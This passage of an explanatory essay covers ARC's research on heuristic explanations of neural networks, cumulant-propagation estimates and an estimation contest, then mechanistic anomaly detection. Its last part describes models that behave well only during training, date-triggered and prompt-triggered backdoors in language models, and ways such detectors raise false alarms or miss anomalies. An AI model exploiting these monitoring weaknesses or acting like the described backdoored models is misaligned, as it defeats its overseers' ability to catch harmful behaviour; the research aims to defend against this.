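The proof is also weak evidence for the no-coincidence principle, because the coin-flip argument had already made the Riemann hypothesis plausible, and it would have been more surprising if the hypothesis were false. Some AI proofs are easier to read than this one. When Claude found a new bound concerning the zeta function's zeros earlier in 2026, Anthropic published a paper and Claude's explanation of how it reached the result.

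### Christiano's two bets

ARC wants explanations of neural networks for computers to use, so people don't need to be able to read them. According to a note to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's confidence in its research programme depends at least partly on the conjecture.

After a work trial of about three months at ARC, one researcher rejected the programme's basic idea. Statistical estimates and logical proofs seemed separate to the researcher, who saw no reason in examples like the twin primes to expect one theory to combine them. The researcher withdrew this objection in 2025, after Neyman's post and a conversation with Aaronson.

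The change of mind came from considering what explanations of circuits would have to include. One circuit might always output 0 because part of it tests cases of the Riemann hypothesis and finds no exception. Another might almost always output 0 because it outputs 1 only when a scrambling function returns 100 zeros. Explaining the first requires a theorem and explaining the second requires a probability estimate, so a method that covers both circuits must combine theorems with probability estimates.

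The retraction was only partial. The researcher still expected cryptography and Gödel's theorems to put some explanations out of reach, called the twin-prime example largely a red herring, and thought ARC lacked results exciting enough to justify its approach.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) describes the organisation's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers "very likely to be true". The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If so, gradient descent, which finds a network's behaviour through repeated small adjustments during training, might also find explanations for that behaviour. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

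The historical cases mostly support the first bet. They are harder to use as evidence for the second, because the years between noticing a pattern and explaining it don't measure the effort involved. Chebyshev noticed his bias just by counting primes, but explaining it required a theory that didn't yet exist. The circle-packing pattern took about 120 plots to find and less than a year to explain.

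It is also unclear how far either record extends to neural networks. Gowers limits his principle to natural statements, and a statement about a trillion particular parameters is hardly natural in his sense. Hilton hopes to replace naturalness, which is a matter of taste, with a measure of complexity. But a longer description allows more coincidence, and the quantitative principle that Christiano and colleagues propose would allow an explanation to be about as long as the description of the circuit.

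Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

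## How well do independence-based estimates work on neural networks?

Researchers assumed independence inside neural networks long before ARC proposed using that assumption to explain them. The simplest kind of network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), repeats two steps. It multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of n² weights to get n weighted sums, then applies the same simple function to each sum. The usual function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in the list is a neuron, n is the width of the network, and the number of repetitions is its depth.

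Before training, the weights are independent random numbers. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that if such a network has one very wide layer between input and output, its output for a fixed input is close to normally distributed, because it is a sum of many independent contributions. Others later extended this result to networks with many layers. The output distribution becomes exactly normal in the limit of infinite width.

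### Using the same weights twice

To train a network we need gradients, which measure how much the output would change if we slightly changed each number inside the network. The backward pass calculates them from the last layer to the first, using the same weights as the forward pass. To predict whether gradients grow or shrink over many layers, Samuel Schoenholz and three colleagues assumed in 2017 that the backward pass uses random weights independent of the forward ones.

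This is never true, but it often gives the right answer. Suppose h is the list of numbers entering the last hidden layer, g₁, …, gₙ are their weighted sums, and the output is

y = v₁ReLU(g₁) + … + vₙReLU(gₙ)

One test of the independence assumption is to multiply each entry of h by the gradient of y with respect to that entry and add up the products. If the backward pass used fresh weights, as the assumption supposes, the total would average zero. The actual total is y, because scaling h by any positive factor scales y by the same factor. The assumption therefore passes the test if y averages zero, as it does when the output weights v₁, …, vₙ are independent random numbers with average zero. If the output weights are all equal and positive, the assumption fails, because y is positive for practically every h and the gradient tends to point the same way as h.

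In 2020 Greg Yang proved that the fresh-weights assumption gives the right limit for very wide networks of almost any design if the output weights have average zero, are independent of all the other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. When this condition fails, reusing the weights can have an effect that remains however wide the network is, like the one the Onsager reaction term corrects for in a spin glass. The condition applies to untrained networks, because training makes the weights depend on one another.

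In 2015, Anna Choromanska and four colleagues used independence more boldly, to model a network's loss (its error as a function of its weights) as the energy of a spin glass. A ReLU network's output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path is active if every neuron on it has a positive summed input, and each active path contributes its input times the weights along it. Choromanska and her colleagues assumed that paths are active independently of each other and that each has its own independent input. Their model predicted that in large networks, most of the places where training can get stuck have nearly as low a loss as the best one.

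The prediction fits the common experience that large networks reach similar losses from different starting points, but the assumptions are far from true. With 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, 100 million paths lead to each output, but only 300 neurons determine which paths are active, and only 100 inputs feed them. Some of the model's creators posed removing these assumptions as an open problem the same year. A correct prediction is weak evidence for the independence assumed in deriving it, as with the recurrence that gave the right density of primes from a bad formula.

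### Carrying a distribution through the layers

ARC wants to explain particular networks, so it fixes the weights and treats only the inputs as random. Most of the theory of wide networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

Suppose we want a network's average output over random inputs. We can run it on many inputs, or we can carry a short description of the neurons' joint distribution from layer to layer:

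1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. If these are independent standard normal numbers, each has average 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Multiply by the weights. This step is exact, because the cumulants of weighted sums are themselves weighted sums of the old cumulants.
3. Apply ReLU. This step is approximate. We treat the weighted sums as normal, correct for the higher cumulants we have tracked, and presume that the rest are zero.
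4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then read off the average.

Mean propagation tracks only the averages. Covariance propagation adds the variances and covariances, and cumulant propagation continues up to some chosen order K.

For a normal variable with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average after ReLU is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. A third cumulant κ₃ changes this, to first order, by −κ₃μφ(μ/σ)/(6σ³).

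We can test the method on a tiny network with one standard normal input x. Its two hidden neurons are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and its two outputs are ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(a + b). Since a − b is x and a + b is |x|, we know the true average of each output.

| What we track | Estimate for ReLU(a − b) | Estimate for ReLU(a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0 | 0.798 |
| Averages and variances | 0.329 | 0.871 |
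| Covariances as well | 0.399 | 0.824 |
| Third cumulants as well | 0.399 | 0.802 |
| True value | 0.399 | 0.798 |

For the first output, a and b are never both positive, so their covariance is −0.159. Including this covariance gives a − b a variance of exactly 1, and the estimate is then exact because x is normal. For the second output, covariance propagation treats |x| as normal, which gives it a 9% chance of being negative and raises the estimate. Including the third cumulant removes most of that error. The crudest method happens to get the second output exactly right, so someone who tested the methods only on that output would think that tracking more statistics makes the estimates worse.

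Tracking everything soon becomes expensive. At width 256 there are 65,536 ordered pairs of neurons, 16.8 million triples and 4.3 billion quadruples.

### A neuron with negative variance

Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 for general arithmetic circuits. It is the estimator that gave (X − 2Y + Z)² an average of −1.2, because it set the unknown covariance κ(X, Z) to zero. If a neuron computes X − 2Y + Z, that average is the neuron's variance. Step 3 then fails because it needs σ, the square root of the variance, and the variance is negative. The quasi-normal closure in turbulence produced negative energies for a similar reason.

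The two known covariances, 0.9 each, restrict the third. No weighted sum of X, Y and Z can have a negative variance, so κ(X, Z) must lie between 0.62 and 1 and cannot be zero. The better guess of 0.81, which assumes that X and Z are linked only through Y, is the middle of this range and makes the neuron's variance positive.

This problem is less likely in a wide network with random weights. Two different neurons in a network of width n typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, so zero is usually a good approximation. The covariances are not guaranteed to stay this small after training.

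### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues showed that cumulant propagation can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. With sampling, the average of N runs has a squared error of about the variance of one run divided by N, so reaching a squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations per layer.

Their theorem says that cumulant propagation can reach the same accuracy with about n/ε² operations, a saving that grows in proportion to the width. It comes with several conditions:

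- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are independent normal random numbers, and the error is an average over such networks.
- The function applied to each sum is a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe the proof would extend to functions like ReLU.
- The required squared error is no larger than about 1/n² and shrinks no faster than some power of n.

The algorithm's squared error falls like 1/n^K only after two changes to the plain version. The plain version finds the covariance of two neurons' outputs after ReLU by adding up a series in powers of the covariance of their inputs. For two different neurons, the input covariance is about 1/√n, so a few terms are enough. For a neuron paired with itself, it is a variance, which doesn't shrink with n, so the dropped terms don't shrink either. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculated the terms that repeat a neuron.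 When K is odd, they also tracked one extra number that sums up cumulants of the next order, such as the total variance when K is 1. Without these changes, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

Storing the highest cumulants compactly saves a further factor of n. Without this, the algorithm only matches sampling.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks from 4 to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers and K from 1 to 4. They estimated the true averages from 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the best versions of the independence-based estimate beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by about 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, so adding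 layers would offset the benefit of width.

These figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes in a footnote that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

The advantage was also clear for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the sum exceeds 3, so the average output became the probability that it does. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with 5,695 random samples, which took about as much arithmetic. Sampling is less accurate than always estimating zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a typical error under 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than this threshold, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000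 times smaller.

The mean and standard deviation of a nearly normal variable determine how often it takes extreme values, so we can estimate the probability of an extreme event without ever seeing one. But the estimate is very sensitive to errors in those numbers. At five standard deviations, underestimating the standard deviation by 5% makes the true probability more than three times the estimate. In a network where a few inputs trigger a special mechanism, the probability of extreme outputs might be unrelated to the spread of ordinary ones.

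### A contest between cumulants and sampling

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd tested the method on deeper networks in the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge. According to AIcrowd, entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts each neuron's average value over standard normal inputs. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a limit on how much using less compute can reduce it. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but the organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

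In AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks have a width of 256 and a depth of 32, four times the depth in the warm-up round. The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations is enough to run such a network about 65,000 times.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Many of these use a balanced pattern of inputs instead of random ones, so that errors cancel. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined such a pattern with an analytic calculation for the early layers. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) describes an entry based on analytic propagation, and *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep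 ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes one that uses no samples.

| Entry | Public score, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| Pepper, no sampling | 19.5 |
| Plain random sampling, for reference | 6.5 |
| *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* | 2.9 |
| skye_nygaard, balanced sampling | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi, balanced sampling with an analytic part | 0.9 |

The contest's software changed during the phase, so small differences between these scores mean little. The discount also favours methods that use less compute. The moment-propagation entry had ten times the squared error of skye_nygaard's but used only 11% of the budget. *A technique census of Phase 1* warns that the published entries are a heavily selected sample, because the prizes for the best scores gave entrants a reason to keep their methods secret.

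### Why cumulants lost at depth 32

Keenan Pepper, working with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, built an estimator that tracked averages, pairwise products and a reduced set of third cumulants, with corrections learned from half a million random networks. Balanced sampling with the same amount of arithmetic was 3.9 times as accurate. Pepper found that the largest learned part of the estimator used 61% of the computation but had no effect. Removing it would have narrowed the gap to a factor of 1.35, or 2.5 against a sampler that skips neurons that never fire.

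Calculating all the third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget, so Pepper tracked only those involving at most two different neurons. In the deeper layers, his smaller calculation accounted for about half the variation in the true values of these cumulants, compared with 93% for the full calculation.

He also replaced parts of a closely related estimator's description with the true values at every layer.

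| Replaced with true values | Squared error, in units of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.9 |
| Averages | 20.2 |
| Average pairwise products | 6.4 |
| Both | 0.8 |
| Balanced sampling, same arithmetic | 3.8 |

The estimator would beat sampling if it had the true averages and pairwise products. This suggests that these values are enough, and that the approach fails because errors accumulate as it estimates them. Pepper found no computationally practical way to calculate them accurately.

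Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, reached a similar diagnosis with a simpler estimator. In the July version, to which he added an erratum in August, plain cumulant propagation with K = 2 had about 39 times the squared error of his own sampling entry. When he gave the last layer the true means and covariances of the layer before it, the error was 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Running the same calculation through all 32 layers raised it to 60 × 10⁻⁶.

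Henry then tried correcting one part at a time. Using the true averages at every layer reduced the error to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, but using the true covariances alone increased it to 100 × 10⁻⁶. The errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling the errors in the averages, much as the two mistakes in Flory's polymer formula cancel. Corrections that were accurate for each layer on its own also made the final answer worse. The error fell by a factor of about 8 when Henry fitted the corrections one layer at a time to the flawed values the estimator produced.

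True averages alone helped Henry greatly and Pepper hardly at all, so their results differ on which part matters more. Pepper had trained his corrections on the final result, which may have adjusted his remaining errors to each other in a different way. In either case, we can't judge a correction by whether it makes one layer more accurate.

Better cumulant methods appeared before Phase 1 ended. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that a second estimator by Team Puffi summarises the fourth cumulants with at most four patterns per layer. It had 48% lower error than Wu and colleagues' algorithm with K = 4, with about 1/200 of the computation. Its error was still about eight times that of balanced sampling on the same networks.

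All of this is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an advantage only when the network is wide enough for its depth. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, was 32/256, or 1/8, in Phase 1 and 1/64 for the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, also a ratio of 1/64, to make cumulant methods more competitive. If the conjectured error formula holds, the error with K = 3 should be about 500 times smaller relative to the variance than in Phase 1. By September, with submissions open until 17 October, at least one entry built on third cumulants was within roughly a factor of two of the best public scores.

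### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that something like the wide-network result holds for every network. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. It says that for each network design there is an estimator, and for each choice of weights there is an explanation no longer than a constant times the list of weights, such that the following hold for every ε:

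- Given the explanation, the estimator takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

This formulation would allow an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator must predict the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error only has to match that of sampling on average over c. Usually, c has far too many possible values for the explanation to list all the answers.

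ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with n input bits outputs 0 on average, but we run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the outputs for only those 100 inputs and give no reason to expect the same from the others. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

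The principle requires only a match because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can shorten. A network's output might depend on 1,024 effectively random cases, which we can only check one by one. For networks with more structure, ARC expects to do much better. Suppose an alarm goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. We can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But this works only if the conditions really are independent. If all three have the same cause, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

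The principle also doesn't specify how to find the explanation. In practice, ARC would need a stronger version, which requires a second program that monitors training and builds the explanation alongside the network, in about the time training takes.

### What changes after training

The evidence for the principle comes almost entirely from random problems. ARC reports mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on wide random MLPs, and others that do so when estimating the volume where random half-spaces overlap, the chance that a random logical formula is true, and the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s. Even for random MLPs, Wu and colleagues don't know whether mechanistic algorithms can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error goes to zero.

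Training removes the main reason for dropping high-order cumulants. In a wide random network, they are small because many unrelated contributions nearly cancel. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so a few high-order cumulants can become important. For example, suppose a neuron outputs +1 or −1 according to whether an even or odd number of ten independent input bits are 1. Any ten of these eleven variables are independent, so every joint cumulant of ten or fewer of them is zero. Only a joint cumulant that includes all eleven captures their dependence, so cumulant propagation with K = 4 would miss it.

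In 2022, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues trained small image-classifying networks by propagating only averages and covariances. Wu and colleagues also used propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, adjusting its weights to reduce an estimated error instead of a measured one. This method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights move away from their random starting values.

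ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights was on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights stays random and only the second is trained. In these networks the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones, so ARC gave up ordinary cumulant propagation. Instead, it approximates the network by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the coefficients as the explanation. The average output is then an infinite sum of combinations of these coefficients. In 2025 ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for a faster method for more moderate sizes.

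ARC has a plan for deeper trained networks but no algorithm. It compares the random network to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a rule that updates the explanation after every small change to the weights, adding the high-order cumulants that have become important. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the methods for random networks apply again. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network could first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the important structure might then appear only in the scrambled result.

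## How would a heuristic explanation flag an anomalous mechanism, and what could mislead it?

If the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a way to explain trained networks, it could use the explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output when the explanation of a model's normal behaviour does not account for it. Paul Christiano proposed this in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report facts that it represents internally but that we cannot check.

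His example is a diamond in a vault with cameras pointed at it. A network predicts what the cameras will show if we carry out a given plan, and we want to use it to choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe. The network predicts images of a diamond for plans that stop a robber. It also predicts them for plans that let the robber take the diamond but tamper with the cameras. The images are the same, but the network arrives at them by different calculations. The proposal is to detect that difference in four steps:

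1. Collect trusted plans, for which we are sure that nobody tampers with the cameras.
2. Explain why the network so often predicts a diamond for these plans. This needs an explanation because millions of pixels have to form a diamond and the views from different cameras have to match.
3. Take a new plan for which the network also predicts a diamond, and check whether the explanation still accounts for the prediction.
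4. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

For the trusted plans, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each image resembles the last. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the images still match, but the atoms have changed, so this explanation no longer applies.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs, not unusual mechanisms. Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal at ARC, explained the difference in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. A network that has learned to add should not set off an alarm when it adds larger numbers than before, as long as it uses the same algorithm.

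Another approach is to look for unusual activations, the numbers inside the network. Neyman, in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons this may not be enough. A simple test treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the output much more than others. It may also miss anomalies that appear only in combinations of activations, such as the product of three. An explanation of the model's good performance would identify the combinations that matter, and the detector would check only those.

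### Five sensors and one diamond

Suppose the network predicts whether each of five sensors in the vault will read "safe", and each sensor reads "safe" for half of the trusted plans. If the readings were independent, all five would read "safe" for (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of the plans, or about 3%, but they actually do so for 47.5%.

Inside the network we find a quantity D, which is 1 if the diamond will still be there and 0 if it won't, and a fault indicator for each sensor. A working sensor reads "safe" when the diamond is there, and a faulty one reads "safe" when it is gone. On the trusted plans, D is 1 half the time and each sensor is faulty 1% of the time. If we presume that the faults are independent of D and of each other, the probability of five "safe" readings is

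1/2 × 0.99⁵ + 1/2 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.4755 + 0.00000000005

This matches the observed 47.5%. The first term comes from plans that keep the diamond, and the second from plans that lose it while all five sensors are faulty.

A plan might lose the diamond and tamper with every sensor. Then D is 0, all five fault indicators are 1, and the network predicts five "safe" readings. We could flag this plan just by looking at D, but nobody labels the parts of a real network, so the detector needs a rule that works without knowing what D means. It also can't just check whether some part of the explanation leads to five "safe" readings, because the second term does.

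The Alignment Research Center proposes testing a new prediction by deleting parts of the explanation. We choose a small number ε, larger than the share of the trusted behaviour that tampering could have caused. We can delete any parts as long as the rest still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted plans. If at least one such deletion leaves the new prediction unexplained, we flag the prediction.

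Suppose ε is 0.1%. The route through five faults accounts for only about one ten-billionth of the agreement on trusted plans, so we can delete it. The remaining explanation does not account for the agreement on the tampering plan, so the detector flags that plan. The route through the diamond accounts for almost all the agreement on trusted plans and must stay, so a normal plan that keeps the diamond passes.

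The rule works only if the parts of an explanation are like the terms of a sum, each covering many cases. If we could delete the explanation of any single case, we could always delete the explanation of the case being tested, and the detector would flag every case.

### A clever defence is new too

The rule also flags good plans that work in a new way. Suppose that in every trusted case, the diamond stayed in place because nobody tried to rob the vault. If a plan then stops a robber with a wall, the diamond is safe for a reason that the explanation does not contain.

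Xu gives an example with two sensors and five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber from taking a diamond. The fourth makes one sensor read "safe", and the fifth does the same to the other sensor. The cheapest plan that produces two "safe" readings is to pull the fourth and fifth levers, which loses the diamond. Rejecting every plan that works in a new way would rule this out, but it would also rule out building the wall.

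To fix this, ARC suggests asking why the sensors agree, without asking why the diamond is there. ARC adds a condition to the deletion rule that what we keep must still account separately for each sensor's reading on the new plan. We then check whether it also accounts for their agreement.

When the wall protects the diamond, each sensor reads "safe" because the diamond is there, so the explanation has to include the wall's protection. It also has to include the link from the diamond to the sensors' agreement, because the trusted cases depend on that link. Together these explain the agreement, and the plan passes. With tampering, each reading has a separate cause. The two causes almost never occurred together in the trusted cases, so we may delete the link from them to the agreement. That leaves the agreement unexplained, and the detector flags the plan.

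A heuristic estimate can explain why each sensor reads "safe" without explaining why both do, though Xu conceded that this sounds contradictory when Filan questioned it. Cumulant propagation, for example, leaves such a gap whenever it drops a covariance. Here we keep the covariance that comes from the diamond and delete the covariance that comes from tampering. In 2022 ARC thought this was plausible for simple explanations of that kind, but it had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

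Christiano also hoped to catch models that behave well only during training. Xu describes a model that checks the date, behaves well before day 50 and does something terrible from then on. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model's behaviour looks perfect. But an explanation of that behaviour has to include the fact that the check always returned the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the model will do next.

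The same reasoning would flag a harmless model the first time it encounters a new year. Xu thinks this is tolerable if people have time to inspect each alarm and add the harmless cases to the trusted set. It is much less tolerable if the model must respond quickly to something new.

### When the explanation is wrong

In the five-sensor example, we knew exactly how the network worked. An explanation of a real network would contain mistakes, and the cases from mathematics and physics suggest several kinds.

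If an explanation leaves out a normal cause, the detector can raise false alarms. Suppose that in 1% of the trusted cases where all five sensors read "safe", the diamond is on a second stand, which the network represents separately from D. An explanation that includes only D still accounts for 99% of the agreement, but the detector flags every plan that uses the second stand. If tampering causes one agreement in a million, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. James Rickards had a similar false alarm when he suspected that a bug was the reason squares were missing from circle packings.

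Even a complete explanation can cause false alarms if normal behaviour has many small causes. Xu suggests that if we flag every mechanism that did not occur in a million trusted samples, the false-alarm rate on similar cases should be around one in a million. That is reasonable if there are only a few normal mechanisms, but if there are a million equally common ones, a million samples miss about 37% of them, and about 37% of new cases cause a false alarm. Christiano warns of a similar problem with his own rule. If a billion equally important causes produce the normal behaviour and ε is one in a billion, the rule lets us delete any one of them from the explanation, so the detector cannot distinguish that cause from tampering.

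An explanation can also record a correlation without its cause. Suppose ours includes only the fact that all five sensors read "safe" for 47.5% of plans. This correctly reproduces the statistic we wanted to explain, but it gives five "safe" readings the same probability whether or not the diamond is there, so it cannot reveal tampering. The adjustable damping in theories of turbulence has a similar weakness, because researchers chose it to match the energies they wanted to predict.

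The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to exclude such entries by requiring explanations to be mechanistic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, makes an exception for measured facts about the outside world, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. It does so because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. The exception is hard to apply to a network trained on real data, because its weights contain many facts about the world.

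Two mistakes can cancel, as they do in Flory's polymer formula. Suppose that in our explanation the diamond is in the vault for 40% of trusted plans instead of 50%, so its presence accounts for five "safe" readings on only 38% of plans. Suppose the explanation also wrongly includes power surges that make all five sensors read "safe" on another 9.5%. The total is again 47.5%, and each sensor reads "safe" for about half the plans, as it should.

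The explanation now attributes a fifth of the agreement to power surges, so we are not allowed to delete them. If a plan loses the diamond during a surge and the sensors still read "safe", the explanation accounts for the readings and the detector does not flag the plan. Correcting only the diamond's share would raise the total to 57%, which makes the better explanation look worse. We can find the mistake by checking an intermediate step, such as how often D is 1. Henry's experiments on cumulant propagation showed that errors in real networks can cancel this way too.

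Finally, an explanation can be right on average and wrong for rare inputs. Suppose D is 1 when the diamond is there, but also, for one plan in a million, when there is only a similar stone. On those plans, the "safe" readings are wrongly attributed to the diamond, and the detector misses the problem. The explanation's averages are correct to about one part in a million, and a set of 100,000 trusted plans has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The coin-flip model of the primes fails in the same way in Maier's rare intervals.

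A change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common, as Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation*. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in language models with one to four layers, and the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline.

### Detectors that do without explanations

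Researchers have built detectors for mechanistic anomalies, but most do not use heuristic explanations and instead compare a new case with trusted ones in some other way. These detectors are usually tested on a model that its developers deliberately trained to use two mechanisms, so that they know which one is active.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions in two ways. Each model was supposed to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 names similar to "Bob". The two methods often give the same answer, so you often can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

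The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, using only four of the Alice names. The researchers then tested them on the hardest quarter, using the other twelve names of each kind. A detector therefore had to recognise Alice's method on harder questions with new names, without flagging everything new as anomalous.

They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen Bob example a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. These are the average scores across detectors for four of the tasks:

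| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on these tasks, so every row had a difference to detect. The city-population task was unusually hard because the correct answers were almost all "true" for the easy questions and almost all "false" for the hard ones.

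One standard detector measures how far a model's activations are from their average on trusted examples, relative to their normal spread. Across all tasks, it scored 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The best detector that used only trusted examples scored 0.85 on Mistral. When detectors could also use unlabelled test examples, the best scores rose to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

An AUROC of 0.85 is well above chance but too low for a reliable alarm. If the detector's scores for normal and anomalous examples follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of normal examples catches only about 19% of anomalous ones.

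The standard detector did about as well when Alice's and Bob's methods gave the same answer as when they gave different answers, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. But it may have relied partly on the names, since detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the test that always used "Alice" and "Bob".

Johnston and colleagues also found that several detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer gave somewhat different results, which makes them closer to what Neyman has in mind. But they did worse overall, and simply combining the two types did not help.

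In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights instead of comparing activations. They record how each change affects the model's loss on trusted examples and on the new case, taking the model's own answer to the new case as correct. If both depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation is treated as a sign of an anomaly.

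They tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. For image classifiers, they scored defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence doesn't help and 1 means it stops every attack without reducing accuracy. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, their best detector that examines one input at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method.

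With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, these scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Detection may still have worked, because a backdoor that rarely works leaves little for a defence to improve. All these results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best score. In real use, someone would have to choose it without knowing which inputs were attacks.

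For language models they measured AUROC. The table shows results for Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters.

| Backdoor | Standard activation detector | Best of four activation detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A user who is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A backdoor trained to be hard to see in the activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

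These scores are much higher than those for the quirky models, but the test may be easier. A triggered model replied with a hostile phrase that it never used otherwise, so part of the signal may come from the answer itself, and anyone reading it could have spotted the problem. Distinguishing two mechanisms that give the same answer is a harder test. Keenan and colleagues also tried their method on quirky models and report that it separated examples by both the answer and the underlying mechanism.

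One argument is that a hidden mechanism must mostly depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal answers, since it would otherwise damage the model's ordinary performance. This is plausible for a backdoor added to a finished model, but less clear for a model that uses the same knowledge and planning ability both when it is honest and when it is dishonest. The method also requires much more computation than checking activations, and it needs trusted examples where we know that the mechanism, and not just the answer, was normal.

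### A former insider's objections

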